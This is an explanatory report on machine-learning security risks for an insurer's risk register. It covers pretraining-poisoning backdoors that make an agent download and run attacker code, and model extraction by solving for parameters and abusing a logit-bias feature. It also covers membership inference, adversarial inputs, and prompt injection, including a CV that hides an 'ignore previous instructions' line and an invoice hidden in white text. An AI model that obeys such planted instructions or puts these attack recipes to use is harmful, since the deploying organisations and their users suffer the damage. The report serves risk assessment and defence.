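Hu, Hu and colleagues did test that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), with a more dangerous backdoor. They used agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then put each through three further stages of training on clean data.

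They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's machines without the attacker doing anything once the agent was in use. In the table, the results for Hu and colleagues are the share of test requests for which at least one of 32 tries produced the attacker's command.

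| Experiment | Model size | Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 600 million | 250 | 0.0035% | Works |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 13 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | Works |
| Hu and colleagues, file path | 4 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 4 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare string | 4 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |
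| Hu and colleagues, file path | 4 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% |

The success rate falls from 92.7% to 50.9% when the attack gets only one try, which is still very high for an attack that takes over a computer. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough to cause gibberish had a 0% success rate here, including on the smaller models.

The two studies are not fully comparable. Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents, averaging about 200 tokens against 1,680 in the earlier study, so their 2,500 documents contain roughly as much text as the earlier study's 250. In these small runs, they also measured success only after the clean training, so it is unclear whether the models never learned the backdoor or learned it and then lost it.

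It is also unclear whether a constant number of poisoned documents would be enough for this harder backdoor. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, each trained on a different amount of text. These were single runs, and repeated runs can differ widely. At a 0.1% share, three runs of the middle model with the file path had success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%.

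The 2026 studies also differ on how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that at a fixed share of 0.1%, success for the file path rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Graf and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning faded more in larger models after fine-tuning on clean data. They poisoned training text to favour one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, without any trigger. At a 0.1% share, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect had gone, whereas the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect.

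The form of the poisoned data may explain part of the difference. Graf and colleagues used questions with answers, while Hu and colleagues had the most success with ordinary prose, such as a change log, that stated the rule as a fact. When Hu and colleagues used sample conversations instead, the figure fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of answering in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. This is plausible, but the two groups also planted different behaviours in models of different sizes.

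### Rating likelihood by the share of data

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. An assessor who had read that an attacker needs 0.1% of the training text would instead estimate about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many. Few attackers could place that many, so the assessor would reasonably choose the lowest rating.

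The rating would also fall as the training data grew, even though the attacker's work stayed the same. If the developer doubled the data, 250 documents would make up half as large a share, but the attacker would still have to plant 250. That may even become easier, because the larger collection probably draws on more websites that the attacker can reach.

An assessor would do better to estimate how many items a particular attacker could get into the data and past the checks, and compare that number with the experiments closest to the scenario. A fraud ring might file only 50 claims in a quarter among 100,000 honest ones, but 50 is more than the fine-tuning formula requires for an 80% success rate. The insurer shouldn't treat 30 or 34 as a threshold, because those tests used a language model that writes answers, while the insurer's model only sorts claims. The tests do show that a small percentage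 of poisoned items is not a reason for a low risk rating.

The poisoned share of the training data still matters for some entries. Halder and colleagues found that an attacker who only wants to degrade a model has to add more poisoned data as the clean data grows. The evidence so far suggests that complex backdoors that have to survive further training need far more than 250 documents. By Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker would need more than 12 million website comments to plant the half a million documents behind the 92.7% result.

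### What the defences catch

A cryptographic hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a different value. If the maintainer of an image dataset publishes a hash for each image, a user can recompute it after downloading and discard any image whose hash doesn't match. This stops the attack through expired domains, because the attacker's substitute has a different hash. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes.

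Checking images against their original hashes discards a lot of harmless data, because websites resize and recompress images. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018 and found 2.9 million still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Hashes that ignore small changes to an image would keep more of the data, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until it passes.

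A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash. If the data was malicious when the developer collected it, the hash will still match. A Wikipedia snapshot that contains a planted edit has a valid hash, and so do the fraud ring's inaccurate claims if the insurer stored them exactly as they arrived. Access controls and backups have the same limit, because they protect the stored copy only from later tampering. The insurer therefore needs a separate control over what it accepts for training.

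Delay can provide some of that control. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia waited a day before finalising a snapshot and applied the corrections made in the meantime, it would catch 90% of malicious edits, while a five-minute wait would catch 50%. This relies on somebody recognising the edit as malicious. The insurer could hold settled claims back for one quarter before training on them, to give its investigators time to discover a ring.

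Provenance records list who supplied each item, when, and what happened to it afterwards. A developer can use them to trust some sources less than others and, after discovering an attack, to find everything else from the same source. The records don't show whether an item is malicious. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where anybody can post, but they did not measure how much poison this would stop.

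The filters developers already use offer little protection. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of the poisoned comments that survived conversion to text passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the real comments they had replaced. The filters removed most of both because they measure page quality and cannot detect an attacker's purpose. Having a language model rewrite the text before training removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

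Because a simple backdoor needs so few poisoned documents, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. If it stops 90%, the attacker only has to submit 2,500 documents instead of 250. Hu and colleagues' prose documents would be especially hard to filter because they contain no sample conversations to search for. When the file path is the trigger, they contain no strange string either.

A trusted hold-out set is an evaluation set that the developer has verified and keeps out of training. It can reveal general degradation, and also an attack on particular inputs if it includes them. It does not reveal a backdoor unless someone adds the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Souly and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between a poisoned model and the original.

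Against the fraud ring, a hold-out set helps only if its labels are more accurate than those in the training data. The insurer could fully investigate a random sample of small claims and use the results to test each new version of the model. This is expensive, but it doesn't depend on the kind of judgement the ring has learned to deceive.

Backdoor detectors look for the trigger or its traces. Some search inputs for unusual strings, which causes false alarms because real data contains many of them. Some rephrase the input to break the trigger, and others compare a suspect model's internals with those of clean models. Souly and colleagues review these methods and note that rephrasing fails if the trigger lies in the meaning of the text. An ordinary file path used as a trigger is difficult for both input-based methods because it isn't unusual and the agent needs it to do its job.

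Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controlling what the agent does, for instance by running it with few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. They did not test this either, but it does not require knowing the trigger. The insurer's review of claims above a set amount limits losses in the same way.

Further training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Continued pretraining on clean text weakened the German backdoor only slowly. About 100 examples that directly contradicted it, with German questions and English answers, cut its success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to contradict because they had planted it, and a defender usually wouldn't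 know.

Clean training did not remove the file-path backdoor. The attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter models was 92.0% after the first clean stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. An organisation that discovers such a backdoor may have to train again from data that predates the attack. The insurer can do that with its own claims data if it has kept old versions and knows when the ring began filing. For the downloaded model, it would have to rely on the publisher or choose another model.

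## What can an attacker learn or copy by querying a model?

By sending a model inputs and studying its outputs, an attacker can learn something about the training data or build a copy of the model. Unlike poisoning, this doesn't change how the model behaves. Both outcomes are losses of confidentiality, and neither requires a break-in. Suppose the insurer gives its brokers an online tool that returns the model's estimate of the probability that a claim is fraudulent. In the server logs, an attack through that tool looks like a broker checking a lot of claims.

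### What the outputs disclose about the training data

Model inversion searches for the input that best fits a category the model recognises. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated this in 2015 on a face-recognition model that returned a confidence value for each person it could recognise. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the search as finding the input *x* that maximises *f*ᵢ(*x*), the model's confidence that the image shows person *i*. The attacker submits an image, alters it slightly, keeps the changes that raise the confidence, and repeats until a recognisable face appears. Without access to the parameters, the search takes about 20,600 queries per face, or 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds a query.

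The result represents a category rather than any one record. In the face-recognition model, each category was one person, so a typical member was that person's face. The insurer's model has only two categories, "pay" and "investigate", each covering thousands of claims. Inversion would at most produce a typical fraudulent claim, which might interest a fraud ring but would not identify any policyholder. Kiribuchi and colleagues also note that successful reconstruction can depend heavily on the conditions.

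A broker who knows something about a policyholder could try attribute inference, which Kiribuchi and colleagues list as a separate attack. The broker fills in the known fields, such as age and address, then tries different values for an unknown one, such as a medical condition, to see which best fits the model's output.

Language models can also repeat parts of their training data word for word. They learn to predict the next token, and they may learn to predict a whole passage from the training data, especially if it appears many times. To recover such text, an attacker writes an opening that could plausibly come before private information, such as "The claimant's home address is", and has the model complete it many times. The attacker then uses membership inference to pick out the completions that probably come from real training documents.

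This attack wouldn't expose the insurer's claims through its rented chatbot, as long as the provider doesn't train on them. It could expose them if the insurer tuned a language model on its old correspondence. The *AI Exchange* from OWASP, an international organisation that publishes security guidance, points out that once data is in a generative model, an organisation can no longer control the original access rights. A clerk who isn't allowed to open medical files could then get their contents by asking the model.

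### How to score membership inference

Membership inference relies on differences between a model's outputs for its training records and for similar new ones. The model is often more confident about the training records. The difference grows with overfitting, where the model stores details of individual records as well as general patterns.

An attacker can learn to recognise this difference by collecting similar data and training "shadow models" on known parts of it. The attacker then trains another model to distinguish the shadow models' outputs for records in their training data from their outputs for other records, and applies it to the target's outputs.

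Average accuracy is a poor measure of a membership inference attack. Suppose two attacks are tested on equal numbers of members (people whose records were in the training data) and non-members. A guessing attack flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members. A selective attack flags 10.1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. Both are right 55% of the time, because the selective attack correctly leaves nearly all non-members unflagged. But 99% of the selective attack's flags are correct, compared with 55% of the guessing attack's.

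For this reason, researchers judge an attack by the share of members it flags (the true-positive rate, or TPR) when it wrongly flags only a small share of non-members (a low false-positive rate, or FPR). This shows whether the attacker can identify some people with confidence, even if the attack misses most members.

The rarer members are among the people an attacker checks, the lower the FPR has to be. If an attacker checks 100,000 people and the training data includes 1,000 of them, the selective attack flags 101 members and 99 others, so about half of its flags are wrong. The guessing attack flags 550 members and 44,550 others, so the attacker learns almost nothing from its flags.

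### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy is a property of a training procedure. Training involves randomness, so the same data can produce different models. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible models:

P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D*′ gives a model in *S*) + δ

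Suppose *D* includes a policyholder's record and *D*′ doesn't, and let *S* be all the models for which the attacker would conclude that the record was in the training data. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR, and the one on the right is its FPR:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and an FPR of 1%, the TPR is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. An attacker who accepts one false accusation per hundred non-members can therefore identify fewer than three members in a hundred. Larger values of ε protect much less:

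| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

A supplier's claim that its model is "differentially private" means little without the value of ε, which sets a limit on how successful an attack can be. The limit holds regardless of the attacker's skill, even if the attacker has the model's parameters. Real attacks may be much less successful than the limit allows.

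The insurer should also check what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers a single claim and a policyholder has filed three, the effective ε for that person triples. With ε = 1 per claim, the highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% rises from 2.7% to about 20%.

To get the guarantee, developers usually limit how much any one record can change the parameters in a training step, then add random noise. The noise reduces accuracy, and a smaller ε requires more noise. Accuracy is likely to fall most on rare cases, because the model has few examples of them to average over. For the insurer, these could include unusual kinds of fraud.

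### Results on large models

The 2025 guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues lists published experiments in which membership inference worked on language models, and others that recovered memorised text from language models and memorised images from image generators. In another experiment, fine-tuning a language model on a few carefully chosen examples considerably increased its leakage of private information, so a supplier that lets customers fine-tune its model gives them another way to extract such information. The entries record that an attack worked on some model of that type, but they don't give success rates. They are therefore a reason to add the scenario to the risk register, but not a basis for rating it.

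There is good reason to doubt high membership inference scores on large language models. Shadow models comparable to the target would be very expensive to train, so a tester may instead use a simpler signal, such as how well the target predicts a passage. But a standard legal clause is easy to predict whether or not the target was trained on that particular copy.

The choice of test data can also make an attack appear to work when it doesn't. Developers often keep their training data secret, so a tester might use articles from before the model's training cut-off as members and later articles as non-members. A program could then separate the two groups by looking for recent dates and names, without querying the model. A convincing test draws members and non-members at random from the same source and period, and compares the attack with a baseline that never uses the model.

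Even then, "membership" can be hard to define for text. If a hundred websites quote the same paragraph, removing one copy from the training data changes the model very little, and an attack that flags the paragraph does not show which copy the developer used.

Low scores also need careful interpretation, because a test on ordinary web pages measures little about a model tuned on a small set of private files. Tuning often goes through the same records several times, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise them. To find out how exposed its claims are, an insurer would have to test its own tuned model, with some claims randomly held out of the tuning data for comparison.

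### Solving for a small model's parameters

An attacker who wants the model itself can sometimes calculate its parameters. Suppose the insurer's model is a logistic regression, a simple and popular kind of classifier, with 20 numerical inputs. It computes a probability as follows:

*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + β))

Here *w*·*x* is the sum of the 20 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and β is a constant. That makes 21 unknown numbers. The formula can be turned around:

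ln(*f*(*x*) / (1 − *f*(*x*))) = *w*·*x* + β

Each exact probability therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. Tramèr and colleagues show that a model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries, provided that no query repeats information from the others. The attacker can start by setting all inputs to zero. If the tool returns 0.119, then β is ln(0.119/0.881), or about −2. The attacker then sets only the first input to 1. If the tool returns 0.269, the sum is about −1, so the first weight is 1. Nineteen more queries give the other weights.

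In tests on models trained with public and artificial data, this attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every tested input. At Google's prices at the time, the attack would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so 21 would be enough to copy the insurer's model even if the insurer had paid for years of labelling.

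Neural networks take more work to copy because their equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker approximates a solution by training. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Decision trees don't produce such equations, so Tramèr and colleagues used each confidence value to identify which branch an input had reached. They recovered a credit-scoring tree with 26 end points from 1,150 queries.

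*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, reports that an attacker can recover a model's parameters by solving equations, using one to four queries per parameter. The inputs can be meaningless, but the attacker has to know the type of model. An attacker who doesn't know it can try several guesses on the same set of answers, as Tramèr and colleagues did with an Amazon service. They also worked out how the service converted inputs, which its documentation did not fully describe. Their most expensive attack on it took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15.

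The insurer's portal would be harder to attack than these services if it accepts only complete, plausible claims. Its brokers' tool accepts any numbers and returns precise probabilities, which is close to the conditions in the experiments.

### One layer of a production language model

Large language models have billions of parameters and far more complicated equations, but *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered one layer from models that OpenAI was selling access to.

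The attack uses the model's last step, which multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by a matrix *W* to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *h* is only a few thousand. Once the attacker has collected *h* sets of scores from different prompts, every further set is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The attacker can therefore find *h*, the model's width, by counting the independent sets. The same scores also give *W*, except for an *h* × *h* transformation that the attacker can't determine.

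OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, subtracted the bias from the result, and repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary.

They found widths of 1,024 for the ada model and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the whole layer of both for less than $20. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them to keep private. They did not extract the layer from either version, but estimated that doing so would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI had approved the experiments in advance.

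Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack beyond this single layer, and no immediate practical consequence of learning it. In a risk register, their result supports reviewing an interface's optional features, because customers could combine two harmless-looking settings to recover parameters. It doesn't show that the attack can extract a complete commercial language model.

### The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

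A competitor may be able to copy some of a model's abilities without its parameters, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Kiribuchi and colleagues distinguish distillation from model extraction by intent and legitimacy, and note that many providers forbid customers from distilling their models.

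On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company accused | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities targeted | Stated basis for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
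| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive replies | Request metadata traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

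These are Anthropic's own figures. Its post describes the kinds of evidence but contains no logs that an outsider could check. Anthropic says that industry partners corroborated some of the attributions, but it doesn't name the partners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) also attributes the accusation and the numbers to Anthropic. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered media requests by publication.

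How far such conduct departs from normal practice is also disputed, a question Fortune (2026) raised. Fortune described the allegation as a violation of corporate law, but Anthropic's post refers only to its terms of service and regional access restrictions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and it uses the accusation to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. Anthropic says the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models, but it does not measure how much the exchanges improved any of the companies' models.

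The account is still useful as a scenario. Anthropic reports that resellers ran large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with those of ordinary customers. The three campaigns averaged roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user could easily reach.

### Defences and what they cost

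The number of queries an attack needs gives a first idea of which defences could stop it:

| Target | What the attacker sees | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic model with 20 inputs | Exact probabilities | 21 |
| Logistic models tested by Tramèr and colleagues, average | Exact probabilities | 41 |
| The same kind of models | Labels only | About 2,050 |
| Neural network with 2,225 parameters | Exact probabilities | 11,125 |
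| One face, by model inversion | Confidence values | About 20,600 |
| Last layer of babbage | Top five probabilities, with adjustable bias | Fewer than 40 million |
| Claude, in the campaign attributed to MiniMax | Full text | More than 13 million |

Copying a logistic model that returns only labels takes about 50 times as many queries, but that is still only 2,050, and 827 were enough for 99% agreement with the original. Rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect in these tests. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that saw only labels.

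Hiding confidence values also makes inversion and membership inference harder. OWASP recommends this control but marks it as not yet covered in ISO/IEC standards, so the insurer might miss it when comparing its controls with Annex A. The insurer's investigators use the probability to decide which claims to examine first, but its brokers may only need to know whether a claim will go to an investigator. If so, the insurer can keep the probability on its own systems and lose very little.

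Restricting a language model's interface disrupts customers more, because they use features such as the bias setting to control the format of answers. Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding customers to combine this setting with probabilities, which would make their attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the problem. Adding noise to the scores could prevent the attack, but would also make the answers less useful to everyone else.

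**Query limits.** With a limit of 100 queries a day, the 21-query attack finishes on the first day. Copying a logistic model from labels takes about three weeks at the average of 2,050 queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed, and reconstructing one face takes almost seven months. These times assume a single account. An attacker with 200 accounts could reconstruct the face in little more than a day, so the limit's effectiveness depends on checking who opens accounts. This is much easier when the users are brokers with contracts than when they are anonymous users of a website.

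**Detection.** A single query rarely looks suspicious, so Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few abilities, and for accounts that share payment methods or timing. It reports that it detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign had passed 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

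Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often defeated published detection methods. Linking accounts would also require the insurer to keep and compare many customers' queries, which creates a privacy risk. The insurer would have to add the stored queries to its register.

**Changes to training.** Differentially private training limits membership inference but reduces accuracy somewhat. It does not stop model extraction. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every parameter to zero. The procedure is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover all the parameters by solving equations. Using a smaller model or reducing overfitting also limits memorisation, but without a guarantee. The insurer can avoid some of the risk by leaving unnecessary fields, such as names, out of the training data.

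A developer can give a model a watermark, a pattern of behaviour that later helps prove that somebody copied the model. A watermark supports a legal claim but does not prevent copying, and the owner must find the copy and get access to it to check for the watermark.

### How one attack makes another easier

A successful copy gives the attacker something close to white-box access. The attacker can examine the copy's parameters and try any number of inputs on it, because the owner's query limits and detection don't apply to the copy. OWASP lists this as one of the harms of model theft.

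Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker saves by copying the face-recognition model before reconstructing faces from it. Reconstructing all 40 faces directly would have taken about 800,000 queries and 16 hours. They instead made an approximate copy with 41,216 queries, about 20 times fewer, and reconstructed the faces from the copy on their own computer. The copy took 10 hours to compute, and the faces were visually indistinguishable from those reconstructed with the original model. For a single face, copying takes more queries than direct reconstruction, which needs only 20,600, so the likely method depends on how many faces the attacker wants.

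A copy also helps an attacker prepare adversarial inputs. The fraud ring can test rewordings of a claim on the copy until it outputs "pay", and only then file the claim. Kiribuchi and colleagues also list poisoning experiments in which attackers who could add training data used it to make the model leak other people's records.

The entries in the register are therefore not independent. Suppose the insurer puts the chance that someone copies its model within a year at 10%. It estimates that a fraud ring would succeed with adversarial inputs in 60% of cases with a copy and 5% without one. All three figures are invented. The chance of a successful fraud is then:

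0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%

An assessor who assumes the attacker has only black-box access when rating adversarial inputs would put the chance of successful fraud at 5%, less than half the estimate that allows for extraction. If hiding the model's output probabilities halves the chance that an attacker copies the model, the chance of successful fraud falls from that higher estimate to about 7.8%. An assessor who looks only at the extraction entry would miss this benefit and might reject a control that is worth its cost.

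The insurer can handle this by adding a field to each entry that lists the other scenarios it depends on. In the entry for adversarial inputs, the insurer would record that the likelihood assumes the model is still secret, and it would review both entries at any sign of extraction. It should list the loss from a fraudulent payment only under adversarial inputs, to avoid counting it twice. The extraction entry can then cover the loss of the model's commercial value and refer to the other entry for the rest.

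Extraction is hard to recover from. The insurer can close the account that made the queries, but it can't take back the copy. Retraining may help less than the insurer expects, because a new model trained on mostly the same claims will probably make many of the same mistakes.

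## How do adversarial inputs and prompt injection work, and what limits them?

A fraud ring that has copied the insurer's model can test rewordings of a claim on the copy. It can also use the copy's parameters to work out which changes to the input would affect the output most, and so calculate an adversarial input instead of guessing one.

### How small changes add up

For example, a linear model might screen claims using 100 numerical inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a score. It outputs "investigate" if the score is above zero and "pay" otherwise. A false claim scores 0.3. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so 100 changes lower it by 0.5. The claim now scores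 −0.2 and the model outputs "pay", although each input has changed by only 0.05.

Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.05, a tenth as much. Typing errors and camera noise therefore rarely have this effect, and a model that is accurate despite them can still be easy to attack.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that an attacker who shifts each input of a linear model by ε can move its score by ε × *m* × *n*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of their weights. The more inputs there are, the smaller the shifts can be. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, shifts of 0.0005 would be enough, and even a small photograph contains more than 10,000 numbers.

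In a neural network, no single weight shows how an input affects the output, so the attacker uses a gradient instead. Let *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) be the loss, which measures how far the model's output for *x* is from the correct label *y*. The gradient of the loss with respect to *x* shows, for each number in the input, whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss. The fast gradient sign method uses only these directions:

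*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

The formula moves every number in the input by ε in the direction that increases the model's error. For the linear model above, this gives exactly the shifts in the example. Computing the shifts takes one gradient calculation, of a kind that developers use in training.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25. People can still read digits altered by that much, but a neural network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

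They blamed the networks' vulnerability on behaviour that is too close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this. The networks it tested consist of many linear pieces, and the original and altered images lay on different pieces. The networks were also less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe an explanation that doesn't need linearity, in which each layer of a network can amplify a change in its input and the amplifications multiply from layer to layer. The dispute matters if a supplier claims that its type of model is naturally resistant, but the attack works whichever explanation is right.

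### What the attacker knows and controls

The formula requires the model's parameters, so it is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can change an input step by step and observe the output, or calculate the change on another model, though it may not transfer to the target. In the digit experiments, images made with a differently trained network misled the original network 40.9% of the time, less than half the rate for images made with the original's own gradients.

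*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites realistic tests in which attackers who knew some details of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers, who know the model fully. It also notes that developers build many image systems on the same public models, which makes those details easy to guess. The insurer's claims model has this weakness because its base model is public.

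Raff and colleagues consider white-box attacks impractical against an average company, since anyone with the access they require has easier ways to do harm. They make exceptions for companies whose data has already been stolen and for companies that ship their models to customers. The antivirus product Cylance shipped its model, and its software included a list of features that marked a file as harmless. Anyone could extract the list and add those features to a malicious file.

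In a physical attack, the attacker alters an object before a camera or other sensor records it. In one published example, a printed patch on a hat interferes with face recognition. The attacker can't set individual pixels and doesn't control the angle or the light. Raff and colleagues point out that the patch worked much less well on other recognition models, and that wearing an obvious sticker may attract attention. An obvious sticker only attracts attention if a person is looking. If the insurer let a model assess photographs of damaged cars without human review, nobody would notice a strange sticker on the bumper.

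Many inputs cannot be changed freely. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detection, where the traffic measurements are tightly linked. Similarly, a claimant can easily change the wording of a claim but not the policyholder's age or claims history. If the claimant controls only 20 of the 100 inputs in the earlier example, the same shifts move the score by 0.1, and the claim still goes to an investigator with a score of 0.2.

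### What attackers have done in practice

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial inputs a low priority. It also reports that a search of the AI Incident Database found no incident that stemmed from the kind of adversarial examples researchers study.

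Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to collect passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that attackers have known for decades. They also studied a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their own expertise.

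However, the phishing data covers only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A successful adversarial input can make a model confidently wrong, as the handwritten digits did. A page that did this would probably have passed without review and been left out of the data. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded at the end of their 2023 presentation that they could not yet prove their claim.

Later evidence is consistent with this but adds little. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight well-known cases, mostly from ATLAS, and found that attacks described as "real-world" often had no malicious attacker or no one who would gain from them. The 2026 paper on intrusion detection repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to evade such a system, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and reports no new search. Huwyler's incident sample also contains very few adversarial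 inputs, though it is subject to the under-reporting already described.

This suggests that the likely attacker is someone who knows how claims work and rewrites them by hand, not that evasion is rare. The insurer should rate manual rewriting first, and treat an attack generated by an algorithm as a variant that becomes more plausible if someone copies the model.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

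Prompt injection needs no gradient and often no technical skill, because the attacker writes the instructions in ordinary language. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the model's user. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) describes it as manipulating the prompt to override the system's instructions, get around its safety limits or redirect its behaviour. For example, a policyholder might tell the insurer's chatbot to ignore its standing instructions and print them.

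In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't use the system but places instructions in material that the model processes for somebody else. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave an example on its blog in December 2025, in which a recruiter asks a language model to score candidates' CVs and one CV contains a hidden instruction to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate. The insurer would be exposed in the same way if its staff used a language model to summarise claims. A repair invoice could include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to describe the claim as routine, and the employee who asked for the summary would see nothing odd.

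Chang and colleagues treat prompt injection and attacks on image classifiers as two kinds of adversarial input manipulation, although the techniques differ fundamentally. Prompt injection has a much wider range of consequences, which depend on what the model can read and do. Kiribuchi and colleagues match their single entry for prompt injection to six entries in the NIST taxonomy, including extracting the system's instructions, leaking information from other users' conversations and compromising connected resources. As with poisoning, each route, such as the chat window or an attached invoice, needs its own scenario in the register.

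### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't work here

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a claim by building an SQL command that includes whatever the visitor types. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a claim number, the database may execute it, letting the visitor read or change the whole database. This attack is called SQL injection, and security staff have dealt with it for nearly 30 years.

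Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains.

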